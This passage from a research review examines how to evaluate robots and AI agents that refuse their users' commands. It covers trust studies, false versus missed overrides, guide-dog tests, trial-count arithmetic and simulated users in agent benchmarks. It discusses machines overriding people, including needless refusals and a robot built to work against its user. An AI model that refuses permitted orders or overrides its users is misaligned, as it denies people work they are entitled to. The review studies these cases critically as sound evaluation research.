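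Briggs and Wasylyshyn used several trust scales because trust can mean different things. The Multi-Dimensional Model of Trust measures how well people think words such as "reliable" or "ethical" fit the robot, with separate scores for performance and morals. The Reliance Intention Scale measures how willing people would be to depend on the robot. The Trust Perception Scale records what percentage of the time people think a description would hold, in 11 steps from 0 to 100%. Participants also answered a single question about how trustworthy the robot was.

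| Scale | Range | Obedient robot | Refusing robot | Gap as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | 0–5 | 3.62 | 4.27 | 13% |
| Moral trust | 0–5 | 3.46 | 4.26 | 16% |
| Reliance intention | 1–7 | 2.86 | 4.38 | 25% |
| Trust perception | 11 steps | 8.63 | 9.63 | 10% |
| "Trustworthy" (one question) | 0–5 | 2.84 | 3.75 | 18% |

The refusing robot scored significantly higher on all five measures (p = 0.002 for the single question and p < 0.001 for the others). Briggs and Wasylyshyn used a paired t-test for reliance intention (t(54) = 7.27) and Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which don't assume a bell curve, for the rest. The reliance gap was about as large as the standard deviation of individual participants' gaps (an effect size of 0.98), which is a large effect. But the refusing robot's reliance score of 4.38 was only just above the midpoint of the scale, so people were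 not very eager to depend on it.

The obedient robot scored higher on some items of the Trust Perception Scale: 2.18 steps higher on "Perform exactly as instructed", 1.80 on "Follows directions" and 0.76 on "Predictable". Answers about predictability varied so much (a standard deviation of 3.94) that chance could easily explain a gap of that size. However, Briggs and Wasylyshyn had found a similar gap in *Trusting a Disobedient Robot* (2025), the smaller study that this one repeats. The refusing robot scored only 0.15 points higher on the "reliable" part of the performance score, compared with 1.10 for "competent". People wished for a good way to monitor the refusing robot's decisions just as much as they did for the obedient robot.

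The refusing robot outscored the obedient one most on two items of the Trust Perception Scale, "Provides appropriate information" (by 4.16 steps) and "Provides feedback" (by 2.69). Those two items contribute about as much to its overall lead as the other 12 combined. But the obedient robot said only "Okay", so the study can't separate the effect of refusing from the effect of mentioning the exit. A third robot that placed the pallet and warned the worker about the exit would help separate them.

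### Ten risky requests

Kuzmenko and Shvai ran a vignette study to help set how the simulated people in EED Gym react. Their 54 participants had a mean age of 22 and mostly lived in Ukraine, and 41% had some previous contact with robotics. Each participant read ten scenarios, set in places such as hospitals, laboratories and warehouses, in which somebody asked a robot to do something clearly risky.

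For each scenario, participants saw one of three responses, chosen at random. For example, when a supervisor asked the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity, the robot either lifted the crate, refused and said it was worried about harming someone (an empathic refusal), or refused and offered to fetch a dolly (a constructive refusal). On a seven-point scale, mean trust was 2.84 for complying, 6.11 for empathic refusals and 6.20 for constructive refusals. Participants judged constructive refusals the safest and empathic refusals the most empathic.

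The gap between complying and refusing is more than half of the scale, far larger than any gap in the warehouse study. This may be because the requests were more obviously dangerous, or because the obedient warehouse robot had done one job well. The two kinds of refusal differ by only 0.09 points. With about 180 ratings of each, a gap that small would be distinguishable from chance only if the ratings had a standard deviation below about 0.4, which would be unusually low for a seven-point scale.

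Kuzmenko and Shvai didn't include a plain refusal, such as "No, I won't lift that," so the high ratings may be partly due to the empathy and the offers of help, or people may just have been glad that the robot didn't lift the crate.

### Robots that were never wrong to refuse

Neither study measures how people react to a false override, because every refusal in both studies was correct. Kuzmenko and Shvai's participants never saw a safe request, so they would have given the same ratings to a robot that refused every order. The warehouse vignette includes a safe order, but both robots carried it out. Its participants preferred the robot that made no errors to the one that made a missed override.

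Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that the extra trust people place in robots that refuse unsafe commands may sit on "a precarious peak", and that a robot that overlooks hazards or refuses without good reason might end up less trusted than one that always obeys. They were collecting data on imperfect refusals in 2025 but do not appear to have published the results by December 2026.

Imperfect refusals matter because they could easily make up most of an agent's refusals. This happens with the hypothetical agent A when one command in 100 is unsafe, so its users would usually see no reason for its refusals.

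People who read a vignette also have information that the person giving the order may lack. They read that the pallet would block an emergency exit, so they effectively had the reference label. A remote worker who can't see the exit must rely on the robot's report and can't immediately tell a correct override from a false one.

When people disagree about values, their ratings don't test a robot's judgement, even if they have full information. Briggs and Wasylyshyn cite a 2023 study by Malle and Phillips in which people's trust in a robot depended on whether its decision matched their own moral view. A high rating may then mean only that the rater would have made the same decision.

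### A refusal that looks wrong to the user

The closest evidence on false overrides comes from a study of a refusal that was justified but seemed unjustified. In *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation* (2025, not to be confused with Kuzmenko and Shvai's paper of the same main title), Webb, Huang and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was evacuating someone the player couldn't see. It came back 30 seconds later.

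Half of the players got the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 nine times during the game.

| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

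The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but trust recovered almost completely afterwards. The difference at the end of the game was statistically significant (p = 0.026). So a refusal that looks unjustified can lower trust at first, even when the robot is right, and an evaluator who measures trust only once could get very different results depending on when they measure it.

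The result was weaker on a longer questionnaire completed before and after the game. Trust fell by 6.35 points with "I'm busy" (p = 0.047) and by 5.79 with the explanation (p = 0.090). These falls are nearly the same size, so the questionnaire gives little reason to think the explanation helped, although Webb and colleagues take it as a sign that it did because only the first fall was statistically significant.

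Players also had no way to check the explanation. A robot that wrongly concluded somebody needed rescuing could have sent the same message, and trust might have recovered just as well. A convincing explanation could therefore keep false overrides from lowering the ratings without making those overrides less frequent.

Other studies of wording examine what a refusal should contain. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2026), in *Beyond Justification*, studied refusals with "constructive elaborations", which may make a robot seem more trustworthy, according to the paper's full title. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) asked people which response they preferred when a request was both wrong and beyond the robot's abilities. The choice matters because a robot that says only that its arm is too weak may seem willing to do the wrong thing if its arm were stronger.

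Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that the bluntness of a refusal should match the seriousness of the violation. That seems right when the robot has understood the situation. If it hasn't, the rule makes some false overrides worse, because a robot that mistakes a harmless order for a vicious one will rebuke someone who has done nothing wrong. Evaluators who want to compare right and wrong refusals should use the same wording for both, then test the effect of wording separately.

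### False alarms and misses in warning systems

Researchers who study warning systems have compared the two errors directly for decades. They distinguish two ways of depending on a warning, which Yamani (2025) explains with a smoke detector in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*. Leaving the building when the detector goes off is *compliance*, and staying put while it is silent is *reliance*. With a robot that may refuse commands, compliance means accepting its refusals, and reliance means assuming that an order is safe because the robot is carrying it out.

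One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a difficult gauge for failures. Of the four groups of eight, one had no aid, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms and no misses in 80 trials, and one had an alarm that missed 32 failures and gave no false alarms. A failure occurred in half of the trials.

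| Alarm | Time to report a failure after a correct alarm | d′ for spotting failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (no alarm sounded) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| 32 misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

The students with many false alarms still agreed with 93% of the correct alarms, but they took about four times as long to respond as students with a perfect alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They were worse at spotting failures than students with no alarm. They also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they had stopped relying on its silence too. Misses reduced only the students' reliance on the alarm's silence.

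If the same holds for refusals, false overrides would make people slower to accept correct overrides and more inclined to check the commands the robot carries out. However, the groups were small and the false alarm rate was 80%. Still, 56% of the alarms were correct, because failures were so common. Only 8% of agent A's refusals were correct, so its users would have more reason to doubt them.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may do more damage than misses because people notice them more easily. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made the two errors equally noticeable in a drone collision task with 68 participants, and both reduced trust by similar amounts. People complied less with the aid prone to false alarms and relied less on the one prone to misses, as the simple theory predicts.

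For robots that refuse commands, the earlier experiment may be the better guide on this point. People nearly always notice an open refusal, but they often don't notice a missed override unless somebody gets hurt. A false override may also go unnoticed for weeks if the robot refuses silently.

Studies differ on whether false alarms or misses reduce trust more. According to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2025), false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do, which encourages designers to accept more false alarms. That is plausible for pharmacists, because a false alarm about a pill takes only a moment of their time, while a missed error could harm a patient. Which error reduces trust more probably depends on the consequences each has for the people in the study.

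Findings on alarms apply only partly to overrides, because a person can carry on after a false alarm but not after a false override, unless they can insist. The comparison is closest for a robot that obeys a repeated order, since the person can then ignore its refusal much as they would an alarm.

### Trust ratings and behaviour

People who say they trust a robot may not accept its refusals. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and found that the correlation between trust and actual use was quite low on average. When experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's use of it.

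Studies differ on how closely people's trust in an automated system is linked to whether they follow its advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) found a correlation of 0.45 between trust in an automated adviser and following its advice, so trust accounted for about 20% of the variation in behaviour. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no detectable link between stated trust and accepting the system's prompts among 17 military aviators in a simulator, though a heavier workload made them more likely to accept the prompts. A study that small could have missed a modest link.

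Yamani reports that in the drone experiment, trust helped explain the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. A trust survey might therefore give some indication of whether people will accept a robot's refusals, but much less of whether they will stop looking out for dangers themselves.

None of the robot studies above could test whether people who rate a refusing robot highly would accept its refusal. Participants in the vignette studies never had their own orders refused, and the firefighters had to keep using the robot even if they had stopped trusting it. A participant who rates a refusing robot 6 out of 7 might still repeat the order, move the pallet by hand or switch the robot off. To find out, researchers need to study robots that refuse people's commands in live settings.

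Surveys are better suited to estimating how bad people think each error is. Robot operators could be asked for these values, which Derner had to choose himself. Trust scores are a poor substitute because their scales are too short. On the single "trustworthy" question, the largest possible loss is 5 points, and a study the size of the warehouse one could not reliably detect a loss much below half a point. The measured ratio between the two errors could therefore hardly exceed ten, even if people thought a blocked fire exit was 500 times as bad as a needless refusal. It would be better to ask people how many needless refusals they would accept to prevent one blocked exit.

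### The missing comparison

To measure reactions to both errors, a study would show the robot complying and refusing, both when there is a hazard and when there isn't. The warehouse scenario needs only a small change for this.

| | The robot places the pallet | The robot refuses, citing the exit |
|---|---|---|
| **The spot is in front of an emergency exit** | Missed override (rated in the warehouse study) | Correct override (rated in the warehouse study) |
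| **The spot is in front of a storage cupboard** | Correct compliance | False override (the missing case) |

In the bottom right cell, the robot mistakes the cupboard for an exit and gives the same reply as in the cell above. The trust lost through a false override is the score for correct compliance minus the score for this cell. The loss from a missed override is the difference between the two cells in the top row, which was 0.91 points on the single question in the warehouse study.

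The design can also show whether people value good judgement or just like or dislike being refused. If they value judgement, refusing should raise trust in the top row and lower it in the bottom row. If refusing raises trust about equally in both, people are rewarding caution whether or not it makes sense, and high ratings for a refusing robot are not evidence that it is accurate.

Each participant should rate only one cell, even though this requires more people, because seeing both the exit and the cupboard would reveal the purpose of the study. If ratings vary about as much as they did for the warehouse robots, researchers would need roughly 140 participants per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point drop in ratings from a false override.

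Half of the participants in each cell could rate the robot before learning what was behind the door, and again afterward. The first rating would show how people react to a warning they can't verify, and the second how they react once they know whether it was right. A longer version could show each participant twelve refusals, only one of them correct, since people may react differently to repeated mistaken refusals than to a single one. Agent A's users would see about the same proportion of correct refusals.

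## Live studies in which people give unsafe commands

Guide dog schools already test refusals live. A trainer sets up a hazard, a handler commands the dog forward into it, and the trainer watches whether the dog obeys. *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (Israel Guide Dog Center, 2025) lists hazards such as a car that reverses unexpectedly, a pedestrian who crosses too close and a sudden drop in the pavement. Trainers may have the handler say "forward" while a silent electric scooter passes, and they praise the dog if it waits.

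### What a guide dog must do to pass

Under the International Guide Dog Federation's *Standards 2026* (2025), which schools must meet to earn accreditation, the handler decides when to cross a road. The dog must stop or refuse to move if a vehicle would cut across its path, and must not set off again, even on the handler's order, while there is a risk of collision. Before a dog goes to a client, an instructor must assess its work and wear a blindfold for at least part of the assessment.

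The standards also guard against false overrides by requiring the dog to respond accurately to "forward" and guide confidently in local traffic. But their rules on dog training don't specify how many unsafe commands the instructor should give, or how many errors of either kind a dog may make. The International Guide Dog Federation's guidance for new schools recommends blindfold tests at several stages and in a variety of settings, but it doesn't specify a number either.

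*Scoring Factors of the Assistance Dogs*, an undated test form from the Australian Human Rights Commission, sets a numerical pass mark for assistance dogs more generally. A team needs at least 80% "yes" answers on the yes-or-no items, two of which cover whether the dog waited for the command to enter a vehicle and whether it then got in readily. That standard is workable for everyday obedience but would be far too low for traffic, because a dog could walk in front of one car in five and still pass.

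In the Pilot Dogs drill, the handler says "forward" just before a real car pulls across. The driver does not know about the test. The handler leaves out the usual hand signal because a driver who saw it would probably stop, which would remove the hazard. If the dog starts to move, the handler holds it back with the harness and says "No, watch!" This lets the handler detect a missed override before anyone steps into the road.

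The drill covers only cars on the near side. Pilot Dogs forbids handlers from testing the dog on the far lane by starting to cross, because this would endanger the team and could panic other people. So a dog may have a long record of correct refusals at the curb but no record for the far lane.

### A robot takes the guide dog test

In *GuideNav*, Hwang, Giudice and colleagues (2025) put a four-legged robot through a replica of an official guide dog evaluation. One guide dog trainer wore a blindfold and acted as the user, while another acted as evaluator. The robot led the blindfolded trainer along a 730-metre course in about 19 minutes. It made all 11 turns correctly, had one collision and needed one intervention to get past an unexpected obstacle. The evaluator still called it "very safe in its movements" and had not felt that the trainer was going to run into anything. This is a good reason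 to log collisions as well as ask observers for their impressions.

In the evaluation that Hwang and colleagues describe, the robot received no command that it should have refused. A single command started the robot, which then repeated a route that a researcher had taught it by remote control. The system had no component for planning around moving obstacles, and if a handler had ordered it in front of a car, someone else would have had to intervene. The test is good evidence that the robot can follow a route, but it did not measure false or missed overrides.

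Three experienced guide dog handlers also walked with the robot on routes they knew. Their walks and the trainer's covered 4.9 km in total, with one collision and six interventions. Four users is a small sample even for judging comfort, and other trials of guide robots are not much larger.

In many of these live studies, a person secretly drove the robot, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026), in *From Woofs to Words*, recruited seven legally blind people to test a robot that described routes and surroundings aloud. An expert operator controlled its movements for safety, and the researchers explicitly left disobedience out of the project. Participants gave average ratings of 3.83 to 4.00 out of 5 to the statement that the robot could guide them safely, but the operator had kept them safe. Kim, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding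 Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People*, used the same method throughout their study of 18 visually impaired people. Such studies can show what people want from a guide robot, but they don't test the robot's own judgement.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human*, tested a robot that navigated by itself. Six sighted people walked blindfolded down a hallway, past two cabinets, a chair, a hanging lamp and a bent branch. The robot's camera was too low to detect the lamp and the branch, so the researchers added a phone, worn on the participant's chest, that could detect them and override the robot's planned movement. Every participant walked the hallway with no help, with the robot alone, and with the robot and the phone. Average collisions fell from 3.33 to 2.00 and then to 1.33, although with six people the second drop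 could be due to chance. Nobody gave the robot an unsafe command, but the hallway is a useful model for studies of refusals because it let the researchers count collisions without much danger to anyone.

### Machines that resist the person using them

Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas (2019), in *Rebellion and Obedience*, built a handheld robot that could be set to work against its user. The user copied a pattern of blocks on a television screen by pointing the robot's movable tip at a block and pulling a trigger. An eye tracker on the robot followed the user's gaze, and software predicted which block or space the user would choose next. The tip moved towards the predicted target in one mode, towards the target the user seemed least likely to want in "Rebel" mode, and at random in a third mode.

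Twenty people did a practice round and then one round in each mode, in random order. The analysis covers 18 of them, because the eye tracker malfunctioned for the other two. Frustration was significantly higher in Rebel mode than when the robot followed the user's intention (p = 0.019). Frustration with random movement did not differ significantly from either. The mode had no detectable effect on overall workload or blocks completed per minute, though a study of 18 people could easily miss a modest effect.

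Every intention the robot resisted was harmless, so the study examined something close to false overrides. The task contained no danger, so the study could not have detected a missed override. The users also gave no explicit commands. In earlier tests with a motionless robot, the software correctly predicted, half a second in advance and about 72% of the time, which block a person would pick up, so the robot must sometimes have rebelled against a choice the user hadn't made. These errors probably made Rebel mode less frustrating than consistent resistance would have been.

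Some users disliked the robot doing "its own thing", while others began to follow it, and one found this easier because "I did not have to think much". The researchers had told everyone that the robot would try to help, which may have led some people to assume it knew better. This makes false overrides harder to measure, because a user who gives in looks the same as one who wanted that outcome all along. Researchers can tell the two apart by recording what people intend before the robot responds.

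*Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022), a position paper that also concerns handheld robots, argues that controlled disobedience can show how well a collaboration is working and can prevent users' mistakes. The robot needs to be right about which commands to refuse only when the goal is to prevent mistakes. To study the collaboration, researchers can make the robot refuse harmless commands on a schedule and observe how people react.

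Overrides could be especially useful when the operator works remotely and sees only the robot's camera feed. *Intelligent Disobedience* (Somasundaram, Kiselev and Loutfi, 2023) proposes disobedience as a way to prevent failures that people cause when operating robots remotely. But the operator may not accept being overridden. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) names conflict for control between the operator and the robot's control system as one of two major challenges for systems in which either can take the initiative.

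A gentler approach is to adjust the operator's steering instead of refusing it. *A Collaborative Control System for Telepresence Robots* describes a robot that treats the operator's input as a general direction and uses its surroundings to work out the details. In a study with 18 people, most runs had no collisions, and people finished the course faster. Collisions reveal some missed overrides, and completion time gives a rough check on false ones, since a robot that often braked unnecessarily would have been slow. But neither figure gives an error rate, because nobody labelled each steering input as safe or unsafe. If the operator doesn't know about the adjustments, some of them may also be silent overrides.

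### Designing a test with a mock crossing

To measure both false and missed overrides in a robot guide, researchers could mark out a street crossing in an empty car park and mount a foam car on a remote-controlled sled.

Researchers could tell participants exactly when to say "forward", as in the guide dog drill. Scripted commands are easy to compare and give every participant the same number of unsafe trials, but the participant is only reading a line. Researchers could instead give people an errand, such as collecting a parcel from across the road, and let them decide when to cross. These commands are sincere, but cautious people will give few unsafe ones, so the data will come mostly from reckless people. A good compromise is to let people choose when to cross and bring the foam car up quietly as they reach the curb, so that researchers control the hazard while participants still decide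 when to give the command.

The study works only if participants don't know that the car is coming. Someone who knows about it and still says "forward" is acting, and will hardly protest when the robot refuses. If the car is hidden from them, participants won't know whether a refusal was correct. Researchers can wait until after the last trial to explain what happened, or explain after each trial if they want to see how people respond once they know.

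A fake hazard has to look dangerous to the robot. If the robot's software recognises that a fake car is harmless foam, the robot may keep going, and the researchers will record a missed override that would not have happened with a real car. The robot may also stop only because the object is unfamiliar, and be credited with detecting danger. To check for this, the researchers should leave the foam car parked beside the crossing in some of the safe trials. If the robot refuses to cross in those trials, it is reacting to the prop itself.

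Measuring false overrides requires safe trials, which should be as similar to the unsafe ones as possible and mixed with them in random order. In a safe trial, the same quiet car used in the unsafe trials could drive past on a parallel lane or stop well short of the crossing.

A hidden operator is the right choice for studying people, because the operator can refuse harmless commands as often as the researchers want, which a good robot would rarely do. To measure the robot's errors, researchers have to let the robot decide whether to obey. An operator can still hold an emergency brake, provided the log shows what the robot had started to do before the operator used it. Each use of the brake after an unsafe command counts as a missed override even though nobody touched the car, as it does when a handler holds back a dog.

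The log should also cover what people do after a refusal:

- *Insisting*: whether they repeat the command, how often, and whether the robot gives in.
- *Working around it*: whether they drag the robot forward, let go of the handle or switch to manual control.
- *Later reliance*: whether they listen for traffic more carefully at the next crossing, or less.

The robot's mechanics affect how easily people can work around its refusals. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three people preferred a style of walking that gave way when they pulled, because it let them stop or redirect the robot. Nine wanted the robot to yield less, mainly because a yielding robot felt less reliable as a guide. A robot that gives way easily may correctly refuse a command and still end up in the road with its user, so researchers should record the robot's decision separately from where the robot and user end up.

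### Why people may behave differently in a test

Participants who follow a script have no personal reason to want the command carried out, so a false override will probably annoy them less than it would someone who is late for work, and they will probably be less inclined to insist. Researchers can give them a reason by paying a bonus for arriving on time. But then a refusal can cost participants money while hitting the foam car does not, which encourages them to insist after every refusal. Deducting money for each contact with the car would partly offset this. The sizes of the bonus and the deduction would then partly determine how the two errors compare for the participant, so researchers should report both amounts.

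People also expect a laboratory to protect them. Someone who steps off the curb after a refusal may be trusting the researchers not to let a car hit them. It helps to ask participants afterwards whether they thought the danger was real, and to analyse those who did separately, although people don't always remember what they believed.

Unsafe commands are far more common in tests than in ordinary use. If half of the commands in a test are unsafe, participants quickly learn that refusals are usually right, whereas in ordinary use most refusals may be mistaken. Reproducing realistic conditions takes a long time. If one command in 100 is unsafe, 30 unsafe trials require 3,000 commands, or 50 hours at one command a minute. Running two studies is more practical. One can measure the robot's errors with many unsafe commands, and the other can measure people's reactions in sessions where unsafe commands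 are rare and a hidden operator ensures that most refusals are mistaken.

Blindfolded sighted people who stand in for blind people are easier to recruit and to protect, because they can take the blindfold off, but they lack the experience that a blind traveller uses to decide whether to accept a refusal. In the trials by Hwang and colleagues, the blindfolded trainer reported a total workload of 48 out of 120, while the three handlers reported between 11 and 31. The trainer was also using the robot for the first time, so the blindfold may explain only part of the gap.

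Ethics rules exclude the most dangerous cases, such as sending a blind person in front of a real car to test whether a robot will stop, so live studies mostly cover slow or harmless hazards. A robot that reliably refuses to approach a foam car moving at walking pace might still misjudge a real car at 50 km/h, which it has to detect from much further away.

Even mild hazards need care if participants don't know about them. People can agree in advance to a study that includes staged dangers without learning when these will occur, and they should be able to stop at any time. It is harder to justify involving bystanders, such as the driver in the guide dog drill, who never agreed to take part. A less obvious risk is that staged false overrides can teach participants to push past refusals, a habit they may take to a real road if they keep using the robot. Researchers should therefore tell participants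 afterwards which refusals were staged.

### How many unsafe trials are enough

A robot that refuses all 30 unsafe commands in a study could still have a true missed override rate of about 9.5% (the 95% upper bound). If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that the robot refuses all 30 is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. A robot that obeys one unsafe command in 20 would refuse all 30 in about one study in five.

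With no errors in n trials, the upper bound is roughly 3 ÷ n. It rises quickly if there is even one error:

| Unsafe trials | Missed overrides | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

A handler who did the guide dog drill once a day would need about ten months of perfect refusals to show that the dog's missed override rate is below 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to near-side cars and to a dog that practised every day.

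Repeating the same hazard adds less information than these figures suggest. If the 30 trials consist of six hazards staged five times each, and the robot always responds the same way to a given hazard, the study has effectively run only six trials and the upper bound is 39%. Researchers should vary the hazards before adding repetitions, for example by changing the direction, speed, lighting and type of vehicle.

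If the robot also carries out all 30 safe commands, the same arithmetic shows that its false override rate could still be 9.5%. Over 10,000 commands, 100 of them unsafe, that would mean about 940 false overrides. A missed override rate of 9.5% would mean only about 10 missed ones. If a missed override is less than 99 times as bad as a false one, false overrides could therefore do more total harm. In that case, a study with a fixed number of trials should use more of them for safe commands, which would also bring the mix closer to ordinary use.

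## When a program plays the person giving commands

A robot would have to refuse 2,995 unsafe commands without a mistake to show that it obeys fewer than one in 1,000. That is too many for a volunteer at a mock crossing, but a program can give thousands without putting anyone in front of a car. Researchers therefore often replace the person with a *simulated user*, a program that gives the agent commands and reacts to what the agent does.

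Simulated users are also quick and cheap. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* that a study with people takes weeks to plan, recruit for and analyse, while a company may change its assistant every week. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) add in *MIMESIS* that conversations with people are hard to reproduce. A simulated user can give the same command to two agents, or to the same agent before and after a change.

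### From fixed rules to language models

The simplest simulated user follows a fixed rule, like the scripted person in Derner's tests who confirmed every unsafe instruction in the same words. EED Gym, the robot benchmark by Kuzmenko and Shvai, simulates people with equations. These people have numerical traits such as impatience, and their trust and mood rise or fall after each of the robot's actions.

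Most tests of software agents now use a language model to play the person giving commands. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the model receives a private script with a customer's goal and constraints. In one script, the customer's card has $1,131 of credit left for an order of more than $1,160, and the customer wants to split the payment. If that is impossible, they want to cancel the most expensive item. If that is also impossible, they want to switch everything to cheaper versions, and as a last resort, to cancel the order. The model writes the customer's messages, and the agent looks up orders and changes them under the company's rules. A program then compares the final database with the expected one.

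Some researchers train a model specifically to play the user. Phan and colleagues first trained one to predict what real users wrote next, then to reproduce the reasons users gave for their messages. Finally, they rewarded it for showing 13 habits they found in real conversations, such as changing the requirements halfway through or not answering a question properly.

### The same tasks with real customers

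Two studies replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in several ways:

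| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| include "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People complained more openly when they didn't get what they wanted ("why can't you just waive the fees"), while simulated customers tended to politely suggest something else. Zhou and colleagues used word lists to count such reactions across all of a customer's messages, not just those that followed a mistake or a refusal. The counts therefore show that simulated customers are more accommodating in general, but not how they respond to being refused.

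Simulated customers also gave more information early than people did. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. In one retail task, the person gave a name and postcode in three words and took eight turns to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o took three turns.

Simulated customers make the agent's work easier. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Phan and colleagues report a larger gap, from 63.6% with people to between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading models played the customer. However, their agent was the newer GPT-5.5, and their figure for people is identical to Zhou and colleagues'. If they reused that figure, part of the gap is due to the better agent.

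Language models also give generous ratings. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human customers, its scores for how human the agent seemed were higher by 55% of the scale, and its overall scores by 18%. An evaluator who used it to rate how acceptable a refusal was would probably get scores that were too favourable, though this study didn't test that.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, looked at differences between groups of people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups, and gave each person four of 18 retail tasks. GPT-4o was the agent throughout, and it also played the simulated customer. With the simulated customer, the agent succeeded in 50% of attempts. Among people aged 18 to 34, it did worse in every group:

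| Group | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated customers, by task difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between the two American dialects was too large for that, and it grew with age. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded in 52.1% of attempts with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, though there were only 22 people in that second group. An agent that misunderstands one group's requests more often may also wrongly refuse that group more often, and testing with a simulated customer who has a single way of speaking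 would not reveal this.

The gaps in the last column are probably somewhat too large. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, and calculated the simulated success rate from those same runs. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the researchers would list it at 0%. The success rate with people would then appear higher even if they behaved exactly like the simulated customer.

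Neither study reports separately how often the agent handled requests it should have refused. Zhou and colleagues come closest, because their participants could record that the agent had not done the task "due to a policy issue" and had explained this clearly. In 81% of the conversations marked this way, the database ended in the correct state, so the refusal was probably correct. In the other 19%, the agent may have refused wrongly or made some unrelated mistake. These figures don't give a rate for either error, because they leave out conversations in which the agent carried out a forbidden request and don't include the number of allowed requests.

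The participants' own verdicts could not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. They judged it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. Some of them had presumably found an acceptable solution that the program did not recognise, and others may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong thing.

### Following the script and resembling a person

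A simulated user can fail to do what its script requires, which is different from behaving unlike a person. Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured the first fault in *UserProxyBench*. They had seven language models play the customer in 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. They wrote an average of 5.7 requirements per task from the scripts, and a conversation passed only if the simulated customer met all of them.

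The models passed in 60% to 86% of conversations. In 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had not followed its script. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which the instructions forbade. One simulated customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. Another said it had turned off airplane mode on its phone when it had not.

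The agent's success rate fell by only about four percentage points, on average, when the customer gave information too early, so a developer who checks only success rates won't notice the fault. But the agent had less to do, and made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations with such customers. The same agent's average score also ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer.

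The language model that judged the customers was sometimes lenient. Jain and Sandhu found 54 conversations in which a program could detect that the customer had skipped a required action, and the model had passed 23 of these on every requirement.

Early disclosure probably matters more for overrides than for ordinary success rates, though this is an inference, since Jain and Sandhu did not study refusals. Suppose someone asks a household robot for painkillers, and the robot should refuse if they took a full dose an hour ago. If the simulated person mentions the earlier dose in the first sentence, the test can't show whether the robot would have asked about it.

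Following the script more closely may make a simulated user less like a person. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. People misread their instructions, forgot parts of them or expressed them unclearly. In these tests, the script defines what the customer really wants. In real use, an agent often has to decide whether to refuse before it knows what the person wants, and the person may not have decided either. An agent that refuses whenever it is unsure would therefore probably make fewer false overrides with scripted customers than with real ones, though none of these studies measured that.

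To measure missed overrides, the simulated user must give the dangerous order as written. A language model trained to avoid harm might soften the order or decline to write it, and the agent would then get credit for handling a danger it never faced. To measure what happens after a refusal, reacting as a person would is more important than following exact wording.

### Trust and thresholds in EED Gym

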